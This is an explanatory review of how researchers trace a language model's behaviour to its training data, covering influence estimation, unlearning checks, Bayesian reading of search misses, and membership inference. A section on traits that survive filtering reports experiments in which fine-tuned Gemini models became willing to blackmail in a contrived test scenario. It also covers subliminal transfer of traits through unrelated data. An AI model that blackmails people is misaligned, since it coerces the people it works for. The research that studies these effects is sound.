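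TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. The same change reduced EK-FAC's result from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost none of the right documents after irrelevant ones that copied the format of the test question were added. BM25 still performed well in all these tests because each function had a unique name it could match. Real facts often have no such unique term, and the paper says future tests should make word overlap less useful.

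The paper traces the failures to two causes. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, although only a few may state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts well. If *p* is the probability of the next token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. When many documents teach the same fact, the model learns it well, *p* approaches 1, and the words that taught the fact nearly vanish from the scores.

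Switching to the log-odds loss and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document largely fixed this. In one setting with 50 documents per function and added look-alikes, these changes raised the share of the right documents found by the plain gradient product from 1% to 100%.

The low scores can be correct, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact might change almost nothing. The benchmark's target is the whole group of documents that taught the fact, which is usually what someone tracing an ability wants to find.

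The researchers tested the log-odds loss on such a group using a set of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. With the most documents removed, the fall grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, using both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The documents ranked highest by the new methods therefore had a larger effect on the model's accuracy. These tests used fine-tuning and single-token answers, so they don't show how well the changes work for long answers or for pretraining.

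### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the rankings with each other, without deciding which was right. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and applied 12 methods to 1,000 documents from each combination of model and dataset. The methods used gradients, the model's internal vectors, separate embedding models or shared words.

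Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tried to predict from one method's scores which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions across families exceeded 65% accuracy only between word overlap and embeddings, so word overlap was a poor guide to how a gradient method would rank documents.

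They read 60 comparisons of the documents that different methods ranked closest to a given text. BM25 often matched documents because they shared an instruction template, such as a sentence assigning the model a persona. Gradient methods more often grouped texts with a similar structure or type of answer, even when the words differed. In one pattern, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated.

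The low agreement doesn't show which family of methods is closer to true influence. Most of the 1,000 documents probably had little to do with any given text, so their order carries little information. The BM25 measure was also unusual because it scored two documents as similar if they shared words with the same other documents. Even the full rankings from gradient methods with and without a Hessian correction were almost uncorrelated, though the methods often agreed on which of two documents was more influential.

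This disagreement makes it risky to use text search as a filter before a more compute-intensive influence method, because a document that BM25 discards never gets an influence score. A researcher could also choose whichever method supports a preferred explanation of where an ability came from, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge.

### Cost, error and checks by unlearning

Text search may seem more trustworthy than influence scores if the scores are only approximations, since anyone can check whether a document contains a phrase. Influence scores can fail badly, and a method that does well in a small test may be useless on a real corpus. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with only 300 distracting sentences per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, similar to its published result, but with all 19.6 million sentences it was 0.001.

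Estimating influence also takes far more computation and storage than text search. Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking an entire pretraining corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. They were limited to about 80 questions at once because they had to keep a gradient as large as the model in memory for each one. TrackStar avoids repeating the calculation for every query, but its index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token, compared with 7 for infini-gram. At TrackStar's rate, an index for the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 would need about 2,500 terabytes.

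A text match does not estimate influence. The evidence that factual support and influence differ does not depend entirely on gradient scores, because tail-patching and retraining both measure an actual change in the model.

Another check is unlearning, which trains a finished model to become worse at predicting chosen text, then measures what else it gets worse at. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that this method traced the influence of whole datasets more accurately than existing methods. A variant that needs less computation unlearns the test data and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the training data, but it was relatively sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A model that has unlearned a text also differs from one that never saw it, because unlearning can damage parameters that other knowledge depends on.

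Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used text matching to check a map of where OLMo 3's abilities came from. They built the map from TrackStar scores, which estimate training influence. Scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 groups, sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, and averaged the scores within each group. They did this for four benchmarks: SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, and three tests of science or social-science questions.

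SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 groups had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the other three, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. The group with the highest average influence on SocialIQA combined literature as a topic with customer support as a format, and much of it was dialogue. Few people would think to look there using words from the test questions. However, an average doesn't show a group's total contribution. The largest group is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small group can have a high average and still supply very little of the training data.

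Matlin and colleagues then made the model unlearn documents from the high-influence groups and, separately, randomly chosen documents on the same topics. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the documents from the high-influence groups, as the median of 72 comparisons per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
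| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, STEM subjects | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check supports the map for SocialIQA, although the effect is small. It gives little or no support for the two MMLU tests, and the random documents mattered slightly more for ARC-Challenge. The study took about 37,000 hours of processor time and covered less than 0.5% of the documents in the corpus.

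Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, cautions against treating the results as a recipe, such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning. Unlearning also had selective effects in two models trained on other open corpora, according to an updated abstract on the website of MATS, a research programme involved in the study. The map differed between corpora, so a researcher can't use OLMo's map to explain a model whose training data is private.

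## What a hit or a miss shows about memorised or unusual content

Few researchers can retrain a large model or estimate influence across its whole corpus, so claims about where an ability came from often rest on a search result alone. Bayes' rule turns such a result into a probability. Suppose the question is whether the corpus contains one relevant document, meaning a document that states the same fact or solves the same problem in any words. Let *p* be the probability of this before the search, *r* the search's recall (its chance of finding the document if it exists) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the chance of a hit if it doesn't). After a miss, the probability that the document exists is

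$$P(\text{exists}\mid\text{miss})=\frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With even odds at the start and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the results are:

| Recall | Probability after a miss | Probability after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 49% | 86% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

A miss by a search with 6% recall barely changes the probability that the document exists. Even a miss by a search with 90% recall is inconclusive if the document was likely to exist. If *p* is 90% instead of 50%, such a miss lowers the probability only to 48%.

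### Rare text and repeated text

A search is more likely to find a relevant document when the corpus contains many of them. If there are *n* relevant documents and the search has a 6% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.94ⁿ.

| Relevant documents | Chance of at least one hit | Probability that they exist after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 49% |
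| 5 | 27% | 43% |
| 20 | 71% | 23% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

When a poor search finds nothing, that can therefore be good evidence that a corpus doesn't discuss a subject widely, but it is almost no evidence that the corpus lacks a single strange forum post. This is a problem because people tend to search for a source when a model produces something unusual. However, Kandpal and colleagues' results on trivia suggest that a model is less likely to have learned a fact from one page than from a hundred. So even if the search missed a rare page, that page may not have taught the model much.

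The 71% figure assumes that misses are independent, but real misses tend to occur together. Twenty pages may be copies of one article, so the search finds all of them or none. They may all be in German, or a software fault may hide every page from one source. In the extreme case, the search would find all twenty documents for 6% of subjects and none for the other 94%. Its average recall would still be 6%, but the chance of at least one hit would also be 6%, however many documents there were.

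Some string filters caught about 6% of the CodeForces duplicates in the Olmo 3 audit, but far fewer of the MBPP ones. The 6% figure is not a measured recall for text search in general. A search for a distinctive name in raw web text could have much higher recall. Recall depends on the query, the corpus and the definition of a relevant document, so researchers have to measure it for each search.

### A line from a competition problem

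After a hit, reading the document is a better check of its relevance than any assumed false-alarm rate. It is harder to establish whether the document explains the model's answer.

The competition problem from the OLMoTrace demonstration is a good test case. It is Problem 4 from the first 2024 paper of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A player picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. The player wins a prize if at least two numbers match and the grand prize if all four do. The problem asks how likely the grand prize is, given that the player has won a prize. Liu and colleagues traced this step of OLMo's correct solution to the post-training data:

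$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210$$

OLMoTrace found a match for the step that gives the number of possible draws, 210. Exactly two numbers match in 90 of them, exactly three in 24, and all four in one, so 115 draws win a prize. The probability of the grand prize is 1/210 and that of any prize is 115/210. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/115. The 210 cancels out, so a solver could leave out the step that OLMoTrace matched. The harder parts are counting the 90 and the 24 and seeing that only winning draws matter, and a match for a general formula gives little evidence about those.

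The match is only a possible explanation even for the step itself, because the model may be able to apply the formula to any numbers. A researcher could test this by asking it how many ways there are to choose 5 things from 13, then searching the data for that calculation. If the model reliably gets such calculations right when a search can't find them, it probably didn't need the stored line for choosing 4 things from 10 either. However, a search with poor recall could miss such calculations even if they are in the data.

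The researcher should also check how the developers used the document. OLMo's post-training data includes examples for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If a matching line appears only in a rejected answer, DPO would have pushed the model away from that answer.

Interpreting a match also requires a comparison group. OLMoTrace keeps a fixed share of spans from every answer, so wrong answers get matches too. If a tool matched the 210 line equally often in correct and incorrect solutions, the match would not help explain why this solution was correct.

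In another of the tool's demonstrations, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool displayed ten documents with the same words, the most it shows for any span. Removing one of them from the training data would probably not change what OLMo wrote. In a Tolkien-style story by OLMo, the tool matched the sentence "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the sentence wasn't new, but the model could have learned it from any page that quotes it.

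### Approximate retrieval or generalisation

Some researchers think that much of what looks like reasoning in language models comes from text that resembles the problem. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model reconstructs a continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources. On this account, a failed search for an exact string is unsurprising, because models have trouble memorising complete answers. If corpora also contain many equivalents that string searches miss, as the audits suggest, a model could have plenty to retrieve even when a search finds nothing.

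Kambhampati compares models with job candidates who have trained on banks of interview questions. Someone who explains why manhole covers are round may have worked it out or may have heard the question before, and an interviewer can't tell which from the answer alone.

His group tried to separate the two with planning problems, including Blocks World, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the Blocks World problems. The researchers then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unfamiliar ones, which leaves the logic unchanged but makes similar text harder to retrieve. GPT-4's performance collapsed, though such changes don't affect ordinary planning software.

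That result shows that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but not that it retrieved particular plans, because it could have learned a general method and still needed the usual vocabulary to recognise when to apply it. GPT-4 is also an old model, so we can't assume the result holds for current ones without repeating the test.

The opposing view is that a model has generalised if it combines several texts or extracts a method from them, since people also learn most of what they know from examples and explanations. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises a common argument for the retrieval view, which is that if a model fails on a toy problem, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, its successes elsewhere are an illusion produced by memorised examples or heuristics. A failure on one task is weak evidence about how the model succeeds on another.

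Failures on well-documented tasks are also hard to explain under a simple version of the retrieval view. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* discusses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A Claude model solved it with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight, although programs that solve it are freely available on the web. The article presents this as evidence against the models' reasoning. It is also an example of a model lacking an ability even though relevant text exists. However, a program is different from a list of moves, and eight discs take 255 moves, so a model could know the method and still make a mistake.

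Part of the dispute is about what to call retrieval and what to call generalisation. Yoneda and colleagues found a worked problem about two numbers that differs from a MATH question only in its numerical values. If a model learned the method from that problem and applied it to the test question, one side could call that approximate retrieval and the other generalisation, even if they agreed about what happened. Kambhampati also wants more than correct answers from a system. He wants it to be able to establish from first principles that its guess is right, and no search of the training data can show whether a model does that.

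The two views do make different predictions in some tests:

| Test | Expected if the model adapts near-copies | Expected if it has learned a general method |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the objects in a problem | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy changes little |
| Alter a well-known problem so that its usual answer is wrong | The model often gives the usual answer | The model gives the new answer |
| Compare equally hard problems with many and few near-copies | Accuracy is higher with many | Accuracy is similar |
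| Remove the near-copies and retrain | The model loses the ability | The model mostly keeps it |
| Find the documents that influence several problems of one type | Mostly different documents for each problem | Many of the same documents |

The evidence so far is mixed. The results on renamed planning problems fit the first column of predictions, while the shared procedural influence that Ruis and colleagues found for simple mathematics fits the second. The murder-mystery results from Spiesberger and colleagues, with gains on only one benchmark, fall between the two. A model may well use near-copies for some tasks and a general method for others.

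The retrieval view becomes untestable if its supporters answer every failed search with "it must be in there somewhere". If a search has a recall of 6%, they are right that a miss hardly counts against them, but it doesn't support them either. They can keep the view testable by saying beforehand what would count as a near-copy and which searches ought to find one. If three searches with 50% recall each all missed, and their misses were independent, the probability that a near-copy exists would fall from 50% to about 11%. The definition of a near-copy also has to be narrow enough that the view could turn out wrong. If it includes every task that uses the same algorithm, almost any programming exercise has a near-copy somewhere. People who favour generalisation can make the same mistake by dismissing each match as generic.

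### Odd behaviour without a telltale phrase

Unusual behaviour can have an identifiable source in the training data even when there is no characteristic wording to search for. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Searching the training data for that sum probably wouldn't explain the reply. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such behaviour to accidental patterns in the separate datasets that developers combine for post-training. Their tool, TURF, traces a behaviour using descriptions of text instead of strings.

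They applied it to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its post-training data. A language model first wrote ten short descriptions, called attributes, of every prompt in the data and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". The researchers converted the attributes into vectors and sorted those of the prompts into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" would fall together. TURF then traces a strange answer in four steps:

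1. It describes the answer and picks the attribute most responsible for the problem.
2. It finds the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are most similar.
3. It counts which clusters of prompt attributes occur in those training examples.
4. It names as the trigger the attribute of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes responded with code to elaborately worded questions unrelated to programming. TURF identified formal vocabulary as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. For example, "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. A keyword search can confirm this in seconds, but only once someone thinks to search for "elucidate".

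Murray and colleagues note that simple keyword searches can be enough when a problem involves proper nouns or rare terms. For example, Tülu 3's output sometimes attributed other companies' models to its own developer, Ai2, and a search for "Ai2" would be an obvious start. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts concern the model's identity. Those few examples were apparently enough to teach the pattern, which is a reason not to dismiss a few hits in post-training data.

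TURF's counts are still correlations. An attribute that is common throughout the data can get a high count by chance, so its frequency elsewhere also matters. For some behaviours, the researchers also changed the prompts or the data. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a typesetting code, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers called a Python module that Tülu 3 couldn't run. Adding LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning made Tülu 3 call the module 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the module's output.

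They also retrained models to explain why Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false premises in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" A string search for Franklin would not have found that question. The model rejected fewer true claims when it was retrained either without these examples or with added examples of accepting true claims.

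Using a language model to describe every example is feasible for a post-training set of this size, but OLMo 2's full corpus has about 3,400 times as many documents. TURF also covers only the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers. Later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what the model learned from those answers.

### Traits that survive filtering

Removing suspicious examples doesn't always remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports preliminary results from June 2026 on this problem in Gemini 3 Flash. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage in which a model is trained to imitate example answers. The traits studied include date confusion, in which the model responds as if the year might not be 2026, and willingness to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

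The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. The model showed both date confusion and blackmail when the answers were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when they came from Olmo's own training data. The researchers then varied the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, they used the 734 prompts for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they used the 540 for which at least one answer involved role-play.

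| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the model show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes, almost as much as before |

The first row shows that the selected answers can produce the trait. A researcher who ran only the experiment in the last row would have concluded that those answers didn't matter. Google DeepMind suggests that the remaining answers make up for the loss because they contain milder signs of the trait, or because they imply a kind of assistant that would also have it. The Olmo answers in the second row may work partly by teaching the opposite behaviour, so this result doesn't prove that the Gemini answers were the only source.

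If a model keeps an ability after being retrained without the matching documents, those documents weren't necessary, but they could still have been sufficient. The data that causes a trait may also have little to do with the trait's subject. In one case, using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts where one of the models refused a request increased blackmail, even though those prompts made up less than 1% of the data. A search for text about blackmail would not have helped find them.

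Data filtering can work better for other targets. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* presents filtering pretraining data as a way to build safeguards that are hard to undo into open models. Specific knowledge may be easier to remove than a general disposition, because it depends on documents that a filter might recognise.

A trait might even pass through text that has no visible connection to it. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell one model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a second model on them, and that model sometimes starts to prefer cats. If this happened routinely, even a perfect search by meaning could miss the source of a behaviour.

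Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. One test used a preference for wolves as the trait. The student model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on the numbers, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The rise mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training. With no instructions, the model mentioned wolves at most 13.1% of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, as developers do in pretraining.

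Subliminal learning may not be limited to the settings that Nief and colleagues tested, since OpenAI's models have shown it reliably and the company hasn't disclosed how it fine-tunes them. But Nief and colleagues' results make it a poor general explanation for behaviour whose source a search can't find. Subliminal learning also fits the Gemini results poorly, because the traits passed between two models that started from different parameters.

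### Models with private training data

When the corpus is private, researchers can test only the model's output. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) present a method for judging whether a document was in the training data. They give the model the first half of the document, collect 50 or 100 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half each one reproduces. A close match suggests the model trained on the document.

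Coverage, one of the measures used in the N-Gram Coverage Attack, is the share of the real text made up of runs of words that also appear in the model's continuation, counting only runs of at least a chosen length. For example, the real text might be "lies on the river Tesk below the old mill" and the model might write "stands on the river Tesk near the old mill". With a minimum of three words, "on the river Tesk" and "the old mill" count, so coverage is seven words out of nine, or 78%. The method usually takes the highest score among the continuations.

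The table gives the method's AUC for distinguishing documents in the training data from other documents. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to use the documents' age and fame to guess which ones were in the training data.

| Documents compared | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Famous books and books published after 2023 | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from after March 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.83 |
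| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries | GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| Examples used and not used to fine-tune an open model | Tülu 65B | 0.86 |

The first two results may have little to do with training on those documents. A model can guess more of a text about a familiar subject than of one about events after its training ended. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the Wikipedia test. When they compared two versions of the same summary, the method did little better than chance on GPT-4o. The Tülu result is more convincing because Tülu's developers published which examples they used.

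Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models resist the method better, which they take as a sign of improved privacy protection, but their results are mixed. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-3.5 Instruct when the two versions covered the same subject (0.55 against 0.64), but higher when the articles covered different subjects (0.83 against 0.65). A newer model that knows more about the world could get that higher score without having memorised anything.

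Like a string search, the method looks for matching words, so a model that learned everything in an article but describes it differently would get a low score. High scores can also mislead. Hallinan and colleagues take the highest score partly because they think a model is unlikely to reproduce a document it never saw. But in experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, models retrained without any exact copies of certain sequences still completed many of them word for word.

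### What to report about a search

A reader can use a search result only if the researchers say what they searched. Coverage of the corpus matters as much as recall, since the chance of finding a single document is roughly the product of the two. A search with 90% recall on a random 1% sample of the corpus has a 0.9% chance of finding a document that the corpus contains. If a reader starts with a 50% chance that the document is in the corpus, a miss barely changes that estimate. The researchers should also say which training stages the search covered.

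Researchers should list every query they tried, including those they abandoned. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per query, 100 independent queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false hit. Running the same kind of query for answers the model got wrong also helps. Researchers should also report whether the search ignored capitals, punctuation and spacing, how it split text into tokens, and how it handled mathematical notation.

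To estimate recall, researchers need to test the search on known positives, documents they already know to be relevant. If the search finds 20 out of 50 of these, its recall is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The known positives should come from a source other than the search being tested, and they should resemble the text in question. A test on copied news articles would give little information about the search's chance of finding a paraphrased proof.

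The results of one search can be used to estimate the recall of a different search of the same corpus. Suppose a string search finds 30 relevant documents and an embedding search finds 40, with 10 in common. The string search found 10 of the embedding search's 40, which suggests that its recall is 25% and that the corpus contains about 120 relevant documents. This assumes that the two searches find documents independently. If both tend to find the same easy documents, the true recall is lower and the total is higher.

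For the town of Velmora, a useful report might say that the researchers searched the whole pretraining corpus but none of the post-training data. They tried four phrasings, ignored capitals and punctuation, and found no page that places the town on the Tesk. When they applied the same procedure to other small towns, it found 12 of 40 pages known to name the local river. A reader who initially gave a 50% chance that the pretraining corpus contained one such page about Velmora could then lower that estimate to about 41%.
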